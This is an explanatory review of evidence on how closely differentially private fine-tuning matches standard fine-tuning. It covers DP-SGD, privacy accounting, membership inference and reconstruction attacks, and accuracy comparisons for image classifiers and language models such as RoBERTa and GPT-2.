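# Evidence on whether differentially private fine-tuning matches standard fine-tuning

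## What differential privacy changes in fine-tuning, and what a match means

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record in a dataset from the result of a computation on that dataset, whatever else they know. When the computation is the training of a neural network, the result is the trained model. To provide the guarantee, the training procedure caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. Both changes make learning harder, and models trained with DP have often been much less accurate than models trained without it.

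Fine-tuning can reduce this drawback. A developer takes a model that has already learned general skills from a large public dataset and trains it further on a smaller, sensitive one, using DP only in this second stage. This produces a private model. Fine-tuning the same starting model on the same sensitive data without DP produces a standard model, and the question is how closely the private model matches it.

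### Why fine-tuned models leak

A trained network's weights can retain traces of individual training examples. The basic test for such traces is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who has a record tries to tell from the model whether that record was in the training set. These attacks often fail against large language models that have only been pre-trained, because the training set is enormous and the model trains on it few times. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the dataset is small and the model often trains on it several times.

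Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured how much fine-tuned models leak about their training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for three passes over its data, and tried to distinguish 10,000 training passages from 10,000 passages the model had never seen. Their attack focuses on the words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. In a training passage, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct word even where another word still ranks higher, and a comparison with the original pre-trained model reveals this increase. At a threshold where 1% of unseen passages were wrongly identified as training data, the attack correctly identified 66.3% of the training passages from WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text, and 82.6% from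 XSum, a collection of news articles.

The best earlier attack had found only 17.5% on the same WikiText model, so relying on it would have made the model seem far safer than it was. Detection also depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, cut detection on XSum from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2, close to the false-alarm rate. For Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, it cut detection from 99.0% to 17.6%, which still leaves many records exposed. DP, unlike these measurements, limits what a better future attack could find.

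Attackers can sometimes recover the record itself. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained a small classifier on chest X-rays and gave a simulated attacker the gradient of one image, meaning the weight adjustments computed from that image. The attacker reconstructed a picture almost identical to the original. The same attack on a gradient treated with DP produced something like random noise. DP therefore protects even against an attacker like this one, who sees the updates during training and so has more information than a finished model exposes.

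### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The set $S$ can stand for any outcome an attacker might check for, such as the model assigning a certain patient's X-ray a confidence above 0.99. Under the inequality, including that X-ray in the training data can make the outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus $\delta$. The two datasets can swap places, so the same limit applies to leaving the X-ray out. Smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a stronger guarantee.

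The second number, $\delta$, allows for rare outcomes that break the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit. According to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), practitioners usually fix $\delta$ first, for many datasets between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$, and then set the noise to reach a target $\varepsilon$. A common rule of thumb is to keep $\delta$ below one over the number of records.

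Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ by inspecting a finished model. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the algorithm and every record in the dataset except the target's. Later use of the model cannot weaken the guarantee unless it draws on the sensitive data again.

### What epsilon = 8 allows

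Many studies use $\varepsilon=8$, where the permitted ratio $e^{8}$ is about 2,981. In a membership inference attack, the share of training records detected therefore cannot exceed 2,981 times the share of other records falsely flagged, plus $\delta$. An attacker who falsely flags one in 10,000 other records can detect at most about 30% of the training records. At one in 1,000, the ceiling exceeds 100%, so the inequality places almost no limit on detection.

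A single $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair can make a training run look less private than it is, because DP-SGD, the usual training method, satisfies a whole curve of such pairs at once. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, computed the curve for an image classifier trained at $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the single pair would allow an attack to detect 99.95% of the training records, while the full curve limits detection to 61%.

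Berrada and colleagues instead consider an attacker who has narrowed a person's record down to $K$ equally likely candidates, rather than the two options a membership test assumes. Someone who knows a person's year of birth, for example, still faces 365 possible birthdays. Berrada and colleagues calculate that at $\varepsilon=8$ the attacker must start with fewer than 18 candidates to identify the right one more than half the time.

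The two calculations fit together. Gomez and colleagues summarise a run by a single number $\mu$, taken from a variant called Gaussian DP. Detecting a record is then at least as hard as looking at one random draw and telling whether it came from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. If blind guessing among $K$ candidates succeeds with probability $1/K$, the best possible success rate after seeing the model is

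$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1/K)+\mu\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Their classifier at $\varepsilon=8$ has $\mu=1.57$. With 17 candidates the formula gives just over 50%, and with 18 just under.

However, the threshold of 18 depends on the training settings as well as $\varepsilon$. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) held the guarantee at $\varepsilon=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ while varying the share of the data in each batch and adjusting the noise to compensate. For an attacker choosing among ten candidates, the upper bound on the rate of correct identification rose from about 20% when a batch held 1% of the data to about 35% when it held 99%. Actual attacks came close to both bounds, reaching about 15% and 32%.

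Values of $\varepsilon$ from different studies are comparable only at the same $\delta$. In Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, for example, $\varepsilon=8$ with $\delta=10^{-9}$ is a slightly stronger guarantee than $\varepsilon=6$ with $\delta=10^{-5}$. It is debatable whether $\varepsilon=8$ is strong enough, since Hayes and colleagues say meaningful protection against membership inference requires a value near 1.

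### One step of DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by repeatedly taking a small batch of examples, averaging their gradients and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise. One step works as follows:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the $N$ training examples enters independently with probability $B/N$, so the batch holds $B$ examples on average.
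2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If $g_i$ is longer than the clipping norm $C$, shrink it to length $C$ and keep its direction. Leave shorter gradients alone.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise to every coordinate of the average, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C/B$. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
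6. Update the weights $w$ by moving them against the noisy average, over a distance set by the learning rate $\eta$.

In one line, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, write it in slightly different notation:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\left[\frac1B\sum_{i\in \text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi_t\right],\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

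Without clipping, one unusual example could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. In an experiment on ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, Berrada and colleagues used a clipping threshold of $C=1$, a batch size of $B=262{,}144$ and a noise multiplier of $\sigma=4.38$. A single photograph could therefore shift the average gradient by at most 1/262,144, while the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation 4.38 times as large. This noise mostly hides the peculiarities of one photograph but leaves a direction shared by thousands of them detectable. Each trained weight receives its own noise, so the total grows with the number of trained weights, which led many researchers to expect poor results from large models.

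DP-SGD is incompatible with batch normalisation, a common component of vision models, so Berrada and colleagues chose NFNets, a family of networks designed to work without it. Computing separate gradients also takes more time and memory. On CheXpert, a public set of 224,000 chest X-rays, their DP-SGD code processed examples about 6.5 times more slowly than standard SGD and needed more passes over the data. Fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=8$ took 42 hours of computing on Google's TPUv3 chips, compared with about one hour without DP.

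### Adding up the privacy loss

Each step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, and the losses accumulate. Roughly,

$$\varepsilon\;\propto\;\frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Four times as many steps double the loss, while twice as much data or twice the noise multiplier halves it. The expression is useful for seeing which way a change pushes, but it does not give the value of $\varepsilon$. For the ImageNet run, with $T=1{,}000$ and $N$ of about 1.28 million, it comes to about 1.5. The run's certified value is 8.

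Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, supply the missing piece. They show that a long run of DP-SGD behaves approximately like the two bell curves described above, at a distance of

$$\mu\approx\frac{B}{N}\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)} .$$

When $\sigma$ is large, $e^{1/\sigma^2}-1$ is close to $1/\sigma^2$, and the formula reduces to the bare expression. So the 1.5 is an estimate of $\mu$. Getting from there to $\varepsilon$ takes a second formula,

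$$\delta=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2}\right).$$

With $\mu=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=8$ it gives a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-7}$, just inside the $8\times10^{-7}$ that Berrada and colleagues report.

Multiplying the bare expression by a constant would not fix it. For the CheXpert run, with $B=4{,}096$, $T=3{,}000$, $\sigma=0.91$ and about 223,000 training images, the expression gives only 1.1, though that run also has a certified $\varepsilon$ of 8. The shortcut fails there because the noise multiplier is too small.

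Practitioners therefore rely on a privacy accountant, a program that computes a tight upper bound on $\varepsilon$ from the sampling rate $B/N$, the number of steps, the noise multiplier and the chosen $\delta$. They often fix the privacy budget and solve for the noise instead. The bound depends heavily on the accounting method. Martín Abadi and colleagues, who brought DP-SGD to deep learning in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), compared their accountant with the previous method on a run of 100 passes over the data. For the same training, the older method gave a bound of $\varepsilon=9.34$ and theirs gave 1.26. A lower $\varepsilon$ in a newer paper can therefore come from tighter accounting as well as from more noise.

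An accountant's bound holds only if the code matches the accountant's assumptions. One assumption is the sampling in step 1. Bu and colleagues point out that shuffling the data and dividing it into batches carries a different guarantee. Coding errors are another risk, and Berrada and colleagues audited their implementation by attacking it. They trained 500,000 small networks on a set of handwritten digits and another 500,000 on the same set with one extra image, then measured how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart. With 60,000 training images and a certified $\varepsilon$ of 8, the attack showed that the true value was at least 2.15. With 100 images, it showed at least 4.33. Neither result contradicts the certificate, but this kind of audit can only catch violations, not prove that none exist.

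### Which data the guarantee covers

Developers usually pre-train with ordinary SGD on data they treat as public, and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. The privacy guarantee therefore covers only the fine-tuning records. If a person's photograph was in the pre-training data, the fine-tuning $\varepsilon$ does not limit what the model reveals about that copy.

Overlap between the two datasets would therefore undermine the claim. Berrada and colleagues pre-trained some of their models on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of about 4 billion labelled images. They first removed exact duplicates, near duplicates and close content matches of any image in ImageNet or Places-365, a scene-recognition benchmark they also used for private fine-tuning. They also pre-trained models on ImageNet-21K, a public collection, but could not meaningfully test those on ImageNet because it is a subset of ImageNet-21K.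 For ImageNet they fine-tuned only the last layer of the network, a method known as a linear probe, so only that layer contained information from the private images.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Berrada and colleagues treated each chest X-ray as a separate record, even when several came from the same patient. Their $\varepsilon$ of 8 therefore applies to one image, and a patient with several X-rays in the set has weaker protection overall.

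### Three meanings of a match

The most direct comparison is between a private model and the same pre-trained model fine-tuned without DP. Both use the same network and public data, so the gap between them estimates how much performance is lost to privacy. On ImageNet, Berrada and colleagues' best private model reached 88.5% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$, 1.4 points below its standard counterpart. The comparison is fair only if each model is trained with settings that suit it, because a poorly tuned standard model would make the loss from privacy look smaller than it is. On CheXpert, for example, the private run used batches of 4,096 for 3,000 steps, while the standard run used batches of 1,024 for 2,000 steps because longer standard training began to overfit.

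Someone deciding whether to adopt DP may care more about how a private model compares with the best published standard model, whatever its design. The same private ImageNet model was 2.6 points below the best standard model. This gap reflects differences in network design and pre-training data as well as the effect of DP, so it can change for reasons unrelated to DP.

A match can also be a statistical claim that private and standard models differ by no more than repeated runs of the same training do. When Berrada and colleagues trained 50 private classifiers from scratch at $\varepsilon=8$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy ranged from 77% to 81% when only the random seed changed. Accuracy on individual classes varied so much that it was unclear which class the models handled worst. Standard models varied substantially less when their training was stopped early at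 a similar accuracy. Fine-tuned models may be steadier than models trained from scratch, but a one-point gap between two single runs is still weak evidence about whether privacy reduces accuracy.

The comparisons concern four properties:

- accuracy, or how often the model gives the right answer, with text quality as the counterpart for models that write;
- calibration, or whether the model's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right;
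- adversarial robustness, or how well the model holds up when an attacker slightly alters its inputs to cause mistakes;
- fairness, or whether the model works equally well for different groups of people and avoids biased treatment of them.

A private model can nearly match a standard one on one measure and fall well short on another. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DP at $\varepsilon=8$ lowered its accuracy by less than four points but more than doubled its calibration error.

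## Accuracy comparisons in image models

Berrada and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of private and standard image models, fine-tuning networks on four datasets with and without differential privacy. For ImageNet, they trained only a linear probe on a network of 947 million weights pre-trained on JFT-4B. For Places-365, they trained every layer of a network of 255 million weights with the same pre-training. The other two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images), contain chest X-rays. For these, they trained every layer of a network of 72 million weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which consists of everyday photographs, so the network had to adapt to a very different kind of image.

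Accuracy is a poor measure for X-rays, because a classifier that always predicts "no" scores well on any rare finding. Researchers instead use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Berrada and colleagues averaged the AUC over five findings on CheXpert and over all 14 label categories on MIMIC-CXR.

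Their results at $\varepsilon=8$, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset and measure | Private | Standard | Gap | Best published standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 88.5 | 89.9 | 1.4 | 91.1 |
| Places-365, accuracy | 58.2 | 60.8 | 2.6 | 60.7 |
| CheXpert, AUC | 89.24 | 89.97 | 0.73 | 93.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, AUC | 79.53 | 81.14 | 1.61 | 84.04 |

On ImageNet, the standard model misclassified about 101 photographs in every 1,000 and the private model about 115.

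On the X-rays, most of the gap between the private models and the best published models is unrelated to DP. Berrada and colleagues' own standard models were already about three points behind the best results on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The best CheXpert result came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, and the best MIMIC-CXR result came from a more complicated network that also segments the image. A private ensemble might close some of the gap, but every extra network trained on the same records adds to the privacy loss.

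The gaps at $\varepsilon=1$ are two to five times as large as those at $\varepsilon=8$. Hayes and colleagues consider a level of roughly $\varepsilon=1$ necessary for meaningful protection against membership inference. At $\varepsilon=1$, the private models reached 86.8% on ImageNet (3.1 points below the standard model), 86.34% on CheXpert (3.6 points below) and 76.40% on MIMIC-CXR (4.7 points below).

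### Which gaps are larger than sampling error

The CheXpert gap is the smallest of the four and the least certain, because the official test set has only 668 images. If a fifth of them show a given finding, the usual formula gives an AUC near 89% a standard error of about 1.9 points. Averaging over five findings reduces the error, and so does testing both models on the same images, since a hard test set lowers both scores. Even so, another sample of 668 X-rays could plausibly have doubled the 0.7-point gap or erased it. Berrada and colleagues also chose their training settings on a validation set of 234 images, which adds further uncertainty.

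MIMIC-CXR gives a better estimate of how much DP reduces performance on X-rays. The gap there is 1.6 points, and the test set has about 32,000 images, which makes the sampling error roughly seven times smaller for a similar mix of cases. ImageNet and Places-365 have 50,000 and 36,500 test images, so the standard error of each accuracy is below 0.3 points, and the small gaps on those datasets are real.

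### How private models caught up on ImageNet

Without pre-training, private models are much further behind standard ones. When Berrada and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 from random weights, it reached about 81% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 93% for the same design without DP. The gap is larger on ImageNet. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a 50-layer network from scratch at $\varepsilon=8$ and got 32.4%, while ResNet-50, a standard network of similar design, reaches about 77% without DP.

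Pre-training on public data alone did not close the gap between private and standard fine-tuning. The best earlier private fine-tuning result on ImageNet was 47.8% at $\varepsilon=10$, from a model pre-trained on Places-365. De and colleagues pre-trained a 255-million-weight network on JFT-4B, fitted a linear probe with DP, and reached 86.7% at $\varepsilon=8$, 1.8 points below the 88.5% that the same pre-trained network reached without DP. As they strengthened the guarantee, accuracy fell slowly at first, to 84.4% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 83.8% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and then faster, to 77.6% at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

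In the Places-365 experiment, which used a smaller network, the accuracy gap depended on the fine-tuning method. With only a linear probe, the private model reached 54.4% and the standard model 54.5%. Training all layers raised the scores to 55.1% and 57.0%, a gain of 0.7 points for the private model and 2.5 for the standard one. Comparing only linear probes can therefore hide an accuracy loss from DP.

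Batch size can distort the comparison even more. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, fine-tuned vision transformers, a family of networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, using batches of up to about a million images. Batches of this size usually help DP-SGD but hurt ordinary training. Their largest model, pre-trained on JFT-4B, gave these ImageNet results:

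| Training | Batch size | Accuracy (%) | Private model behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, $\varepsilon=10$ | about 1 million | 81.0 | |
| Standard, same batch size | about 1 million | 82.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, linear probe | 512 | 86.9 | 5.9 |
| Standard, all layers | 512 | 88.7 | 7.7 |

The three gaps are all correct, but they measure different things. The 1.5-point gap measures the effect of clipping and noise alone. Someone deciding whether to use DP would train the standard model with the settings that suit it, so the relevant gap for that decision is 7.7 points. In another of their experiments, the private model scored higher only because the standard run had gone badly. A linear probe on a different network, trained with a million-image batch and a simpler optimiser, reached 49.2% with DP and 46.1% without, whereas the standard probe on that network reached 82.9% with batches of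 512.

Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues then adjusted the settings further and fitted the last layer in a single step, using the entire training set as one batch. This gave an accuracy of 81.7% for $\varepsilon$ between 4 and 10, and 81.1% at $\varepsilon=1$. They also found that the gap to the best standard model shrank as networks grew. For linear probes, the gap was 7.5 percentage points with a large transformer and 6.2 with a larger one.

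A linear probe is a simple enough problem to allow methods other than DP-SGD. Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, started from Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope to choose each step. Protecting the curvature normally takes a lot of noise, because it differs for every class and changes at every step. They replaced it with the covariance of the features,

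$$G=\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top},$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that the frozen network produces for image $i$. This matrix depends only on the images, not on their labels or on the current weights. A program can therefore add noise to it once and reuse the result $\tilde G$ for every class and every step. The weights $\theta_j$ for class $j$ then change by

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j-\eta\,\tilde G^{-1}\tilde g_j,$$

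where $\tilde g_j$ is the noisy gradient for that class and $\eta$ the learning rate.

With features from a very large vision transformer, this method reached 88.0% on ImageNet at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 88.9% for the best standard method on the same features. At the much stronger guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.1$, it still reached 84.3%. On CIFAR-10, both private and standard models reached 98.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the private model reached 90.1% and the standard model 90.6%. These are the closest matches in the image literature covered here, but all the standard models are linear probes. The best ImageNet model of any kind at the time reached 91%, three points above the private result.

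Matches this close depend on very good public data. In *Leveraging transfer learning for large scale differentially private image classification*, a summary of both projects, Mehta and Krichene (2023) name this as the most important limitation, since a large, trustworthy public dataset can be hard to find and vet. JFT-4B is also internal to Google, so outsiders cannot repeat the pre-training. When Berrada and colleagues replaced it with the public ImageNet-21K, their private model's accuracy on Places-365 fell from 58.2% to 56.6%. Critics also object that JFT and ImageNet contain similar photographs from the web. The X-ray results are better evidence on this point because their pre-training data was public and unlike the private images.

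Researchers usually train many trial models on the private data to find good settings, and each trial can leak a little information through the settings they choose. De and colleagues did not include this leakage in their reported values of $\varepsilon$. A developer who included it would have to add more noise or accept a larger $\varepsilon$, so the published accuracies are somewhat optimistic for a given privacy guarantee.

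### The computing cost

Private fine-tuning on CheXpert took 42 hours, compared with one hour for standard fine-tuning. The private run used larger batches and more steps, so it processed six times as many images, and it took about 6.5 times as long on each one. Together, these two factors predict a 39-fold increase in training time, which explains nearly all of the difference. On MIMIC-CXR, private fine-tuning took 37 hours, compared with about one hour for standard fine-tuning.

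Training with stronger privacy took less compute. The CheXpert run at $\varepsilon=0.5$ took three hours because Berrada and colleagues cut it from 3,000 steps to 188 to save privacy budget. The slowdown per image also depends on the network and the code. De and colleagues measured a factor of about nine for a 50-layer network.

A linear probe avoids most of the computation. The frozen layers always produce the same features for the same image, so a developer can compute them once, store them and run DP-SGD on the last layer alone. This let Berrada and colleagues use a network of 947 million weights on ImageNet. However, a linear probe can be less accurate than training all layers. On CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon=8$, De and colleagues got 77.6% from a linear probe and 81.8% from training all layers. At $\varepsilon=1$ the probe did better, with 70.3% against 67.4%.

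### When there are few examples per class

Every dataset in Berrada and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison has more than 200,000 training images, while a hospital department or a small company may have a few hundred. DP-SGD hides each example's contribution in a noisy average gradient. In a small dataset, each example makes up more of that average, so hiding it takes more noise. If each batch is the whole dataset of $N$ images, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has standard deviation $\sigma C/N$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier and $C$ is the clipping norm. With $\sigma$ and $C$ fixed, the noise is therefore 200 times as large for 1,000 images as for 200,000.

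In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) compared the accuracy of fine-tuning with and without DP on two networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. They varied the number of training images per class, the privacy level and the part of the network they trained. For each combination, they searched for good settings separately for DP and non-DP training. Like De and colleagues, they did not count the privacy lost in the search.

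Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many more images a private model needs to match a standard model trained on five or ten images per class. It needs about four to eight times as many at $\varepsilon=8$ and about 20 to 35 times as many at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=1$, matching a standard model trained on ten images per class would therefore take 200 to 350 per class, with linear probes at the lower end of that range and training all layers at the upper end. The multipliers are approximate because the researchers interpolated between dataset sizes and set $\delta$ to one over the number of images, so the privacy guarantee changed slightly as the data grew.

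The task matters as well. To measure how far the pre-trained features are from what a task needs, Tobaben and colleagues compared two standard models, one trained in all layers and one as a linear probe:

$$\text{transfer difficulty}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{all layers}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{linear probe}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{all layers}}}.$$

CIFAR-10 scores 1.0, CIFAR-100 scores 7.8, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, scores 52.9. With 100 images per class, the private model exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at $\varepsilon=1$. With the same number of images per class on SVHN, it reached just over 20% at $\varepsilon=2$, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten digits. Even with 500 images per class, it was still much less accurate on SVHN than the standard model.

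This limits how far the X-ray result generalizes. Berrada and colleagues showed that private fine-tuning can work when the private images look nothing like the pre-training data, but they used hundreds of thousands of X-rays. With little data and an unfamiliar task, the private model lacks both good features to start from and enough examples to learn new ones.

Tobaben and colleagues also tested VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training images each. Averaged over the tasks, private models were less accurate than standard ones at every privacy level tested. Training all layers was the most accurate method without DP but the least accurate with it. With DP, training small adapters, which rescale and shift the signals inside a frozen network, worked better in most cases and was slightly ahead of linear probes.

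The gap can also widen when the privacy guarantee covers all of a person's data instead of each image separately. Tobaben and colleagues simulated training across many people's devices using FLAIR, a collection of photographs from about 50,000 users. The best private model, with a guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$ for each user's data, scored 59% on macro average precision, which averages ranking quality over the labels. The best standard model scored 74.7%.

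Owners of small datasets have the most to gain from DP, because standard fine-tuning leaks most when data is scarce, but they also lose the most accuracy by using it. With ten images per class from CIFAR-100, a membership inference attack identified 82.2% of the training images of a standard linear probe at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for a private model with adapters at $\varepsilon=2$. Standard models in this setting usually classified every training image correctly but did much worse on new ones, a sign that they had memorised the training set. Private models scored about equally on both.

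### Newer results with smaller public models

More recent work has tried to improve the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) clips gradients and adds noise as in DP-SGD, but then updates only a small share of the weights at each step, those with the largest accumulated signal. The rest of the signal carries over to later steps. This uses no extra privacy budget because it happens after the noise is added.

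Trained from scratch on ImageNet at $\varepsilon=8$, their method reached 38.1% accuracy, compared with De and colleagues' 32.4%. It used eight H100 processors for 8.5 days, while the DP-SGD run they compared it with used 32 for four days. Their method therefore needed about half the processor time, though the two runs used different networks. An earlier private model had reached 39.2% with more extensive tuning. Private training from scratch thus still reaches about half the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50.

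The fine-tuning results are more useful here because they include standard baselines. Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, at $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, private | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-100, private | CIFAR-100, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 92.5 | 97.2 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
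| DeiT-Small | 96.2 | 98.1 | 78.8 | 88.2 |
| DeiT-Base | 97.1 | 98.5 | 83.6 | 90.5 |

DP-MicroAdam beat two competing private methods in five of the six comparisons. The exception was DeiT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, where one competitor reached 93.8%. The gap between private and non-private accuracy shrank as the network grew, from 4.7 points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.2 to 6.9 on CIFAR-100. Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues also found a smaller gap in larger networks. CIFAR-100 is the harder test for a private model, with 500 training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

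Three years earlier, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues found a gap of only half a point on the same dataset and at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. They used a much larger network pre-trained on far more images, and compared only linear probes. Their private model reached 90.1%, close to the standard DeiT-Base's 90.5%. A developer limited to a modest public model can more realistically expect to lose about seven points on a task like CIFAR-100.

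## Accuracy and text quality comparisons in language models

Before 2021, most researchers expected DP-SGD to work badly on large language models, because the total noise grows with the number of trained weights. With $p$ trained weights, the noise added to the summed gradients has a length of about $C\sigma\sqrt{p}$, and for a model of 355 million weights $\sqrt{p}$ is nearly 19,000. In early experiments, private language models were indeed either much less accurate than standard ones or had privacy guarantees too weak to offer much protection, with $\varepsilon$ of 100 or more in one case.

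Two papers from October 2021 changed the expectation: the first version of *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022), by Yu, Naik and colleagues, and *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), by Li, Tramèr and colleagues.

### Sentence classification

Both groups fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, on the same four tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right about a third of the time. In QQP it judges whether two questions mean the same thing, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while Li and colleagues trained the whole network. The table shows accuracy in percent for RoBERTa-Large,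 which has 355 million weights.

| Task | Standard | Yu and colleagues, $\varepsilon=6.7$ | Li and colleagues, $\varepsilon=8$ | Li and colleagues, $\varepsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Average | 93.4 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 89.2 |

The two groups' privacy guarantees are closer than they appear, because Li and colleagues calculated $\varepsilon=8$ with a looser accounting method. Tighter accounting gives about 7.2 for the same MNLI run. The standard fine-tuning scores come from RoBERTa's developers, not from either group's own runs, so differences in code may explain a little of each gap in accuracy.

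An average loss of three points is much smaller than researchers had expected, but it looks larger as a relative increase in mistakes. On MNLI, Yu and colleagues' private model is wrong on 12.2% of pairs and the standard model on 9.8%, so the private model makes about a quarter more mistakes. On QQP it makes about 60% more. Strengthening the guarantee from $\varepsilon=8$ to $\varepsilon=3$ had a smaller effect, lowering Li and colleagues' scores by less than a point on average.

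Part of Li and colleagues' success came from rewording classification tasks as filling in a missing word, which RoBERTa had already been trained to do. The usual method adds an output layer with random weights, which must then be trained with noisy gradients. Li and colleagues instead added "It is" and a blank after a film review, and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" in the blank. For RoBERTa-Base, which has 125 million weights, this raised accuracy on SST-2 after private fine-tuning from 85.9% to 92.1% at $\varepsilon=8$.

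The smaller model also lost more accuracy under differentially private fine-tuning. With Yu and colleagues' method, RoBERTa-Base scored 83.5% on MNLI, compared with 87.6% without DP. This gap was 4.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for RoBERTa-Large.

### Generated text

For text generation, both groups fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn structured data into sentences. The E2E dataset contains short restaurant descriptions, and DART contains harder, more varied material, including tables from Wikipedia. The usual measure is BLEU, which compares the model's text with sentences that people wrote from the same data:

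$$\text{BLEU}=100\; b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the model's text that also occur in the human version, and $b$ penalizes text that is too short. A score of 100 means identical wording. Even good text scores far lower, because a fact can be worded in many ways.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 with LoRA, at $\varepsilon=6.0$ on E2E and $\varepsilon=6.8$ on DART. They report no score for standard fine-tuning of the smallest model.

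| GPT-2 size | Weights | E2E, private | E2E, standard | DART, private | DART, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 63.8 | – | 38.5 | – |
| Medium | 345 million | 65.5 | 70.4 | 42.0 | 47.1 |
| Large | 774 million | 66.7 | 70.4 | 43.1 | 47.5 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 66.1 | 69.4 | 43.8 | 48.1 |

The paper's abstract compares all four private DART scores with GPT-2-XL's non-private baseline of 48.1, so the small model's gap reflects its size as well as DP. When the private and non-private models are the same size, the gaps are 5.1, 4.4 and 4.3 points.

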